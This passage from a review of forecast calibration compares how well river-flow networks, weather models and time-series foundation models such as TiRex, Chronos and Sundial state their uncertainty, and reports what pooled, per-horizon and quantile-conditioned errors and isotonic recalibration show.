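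Across the lowest nine tenths of predicted flows, the typical error grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.3, so forecasts with twice the spread had typical errors about 2.5 times as large. Multiplying every spread by the same number therefore wouldn't fix the ensemble, because a multiplier that was right for ordinary flows would be too small for floods.

### General time-series models

A time-series foundation model learns from many series in different fields and forecasts new series without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on six datasets, including daily crime counts, blood glucose and monthly patent numbers. They also tested ARIMA, a statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both fitted separately to each dataset.

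The main measure was the average absolute residual across the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, with all forecast steps pooled. It was about 0.05 or less for the foundation models on every dataset except patents, and the two fitted models generally did worse. An error of 0.05 is not negligible. Normal forecasts with the right centre would have this error if their spread were about 27% too small, and their 80% intervals would then contain only 65% of outcomes.

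To find the direction of the errors, Adler and colleagues used a signed centred error:

centred error = average over λ of (λ − observed coverage of the central interval with nominal coverage λ)

with λ = 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A positive value means that the intervals contain too few outcomes, whether from a lack of spread or from a bias. Except on the patent data, where all the models were overconfident, the foundation models showed no consistent direction. ARIMA and N-BEATS were consistently underconfident.

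Some models make long forecasts by predicting a limited number of steps at a time, then treating their own predictions as data and continuing from there. All of these models were overconfident in long forecasts. With one common method and only 16 or 32 steps at a time, the centred error was often above 0.15. Drawing many random paths from the forecast distributions worked better, and so did predicting more steps at once.

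On the glucose data, ARIMA wrongly appeared to be the best-calibrated model under a score similar to the CRPS, because that score also rewards accuracy.

### How much did pooling hide?

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, published in November 2026, tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and measured how much error the pooled figure leaves out. Pooling lets residuals at different forecast steps offset each other, as the previous section described. The paper's per-horizon error avoids this by treating each step separately, and its quantile-conditioned error also separates cases with different forecast quantiles.

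For example, suppose 90% of outcomes fall at or below the 0.8-quantile one step ahead, but only 70% do ten steps ahead. Pooling the two horizons gives 80%, so the pooled error at this level is zero, but the per-horizon error is 0.10. By the triangle inequality, the per-horizon error is at least as large as the pooled error, and the quantile-conditioned error is at least as large as the per-horizon error.

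The per-horizon error was larger than the pooled error in 98% of the combinations of model and dataset, by 40% on average. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Pooled | Per-horizon | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5 (base) | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
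| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The pooled results for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt agree with those of Adler and colleagues, but neither model is as well calibrated as its pooled error suggests. The finer measures also change how the models compare. TimesFM's pooled error is 47% larger than Chronos-Bolt's, while its quantile-conditioned error is only 4% larger.

Chance variation accounts for part of the increase, because smaller groups have noisier frequencies. The researchers estimated that noise alone explained roughly half or more of the difference between the quantile-conditioned and per-horizon errors. With at least 50 forecast windows, the remaining difference was statistically significant in 69% of the combinations, and the difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors was significant in 86%.

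For example, when the model Moirai-Small predicted an air pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile, so its forecasts of peaks were too high. This didn't show in the pooled figure because errors at low predictions went in the opposite direction. Random error in the forecast quantiles could produce a similar pattern, as it did in the small climate ensembles in an earlier section, but the researchers report that their conclusions held when they changed the number of samples.

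### What recalibration achieved

The researchers then used past outcomes to relabel the forecast probabilities. They fitted one curve for each model and dataset to the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested it on later ones. With isotonic regression, the pooled error fell by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The per-horizon error improved in only 62% of the model and dataset combinations.

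In principle, a single curve can remove the pooled error completely, but it can't correct errors that differ between horizons. The researchers prove that no curve can reduce the per-horizon error below half the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors. They also construct cases in which every curve that removes the pooled error makes the quantile-conditioned error much worse.

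Recalibration worked best for models with large errors in the same direction throughout. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, and relabelling cut its pooled error by 58%. For the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, it cut the error by between 9% and 24%.

When the researchers fitted the curves to randomly chosen windows instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67% rather than 37%. Forecasters can't do this, because it uses information from the future. The difference suggests that the models' errors changed over time.

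### Comparing the results across fields

The studies use different measures, but some of the results can be put on the same scale, with spread divided by typical error:

| Forecasts | Spread divided by error |
|---|---|
| McGibbon and colleagues: weather, day 5 | 0.97–1.00 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*: station temperature | 0.84–0.93 |
| Gallant and Wilson: lowest tenth of predicted river flows | 0.48 |
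| Gallant and Wilson: highest tenth of predicted river flows | 0.23 |
| *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*: Sundial | About 0.4 |

The figure for Sundial comes from the coverage of its 80% intervals and assumes that its forecasts are normally distributed with the right centre. Much of the difference between the weather models and the river networks comes from their training. The weather models were trained to produce members that resemble samples of real outcomes, while each river network was trained to produce a best guess. Sundial also generates samples, but unlike the weather models, it was forecasting series from datasets it had not been specifically trained on.

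In every field, good calibration in one setting failed to carry over to another. It declined from the grid to the stations, from weather to climate, from ordinary flows to floods, and from short forecasts to long ones that took the model's own predictions as input. Some forecasts were underconfident rather than overconfident. ARIMA, N-BEATS, the six-hourly version of ACE2.5-ERA5 and ECMWF's first-day forecasts all had too much spread.

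The results of comparisons between systems depended more on which check was used. GenCast's simpler version had a better CRPS but worse calibration than ECMWF's ensemble. The same was true of ECMWF's first-day forecasts compared with the end-to-end system's, and of SimCast-S2S compared with ECMWF outside the tropics.

The river and time-series results also both show that a single correction for all cases isn't enough. The right correction depends on the predicted flow for rivers, and on the horizon and the forecast value for time series. One way to make such corrections is to estimate separate calibration curves, as Cucuzzella and colleagues did for tropical cyclones.
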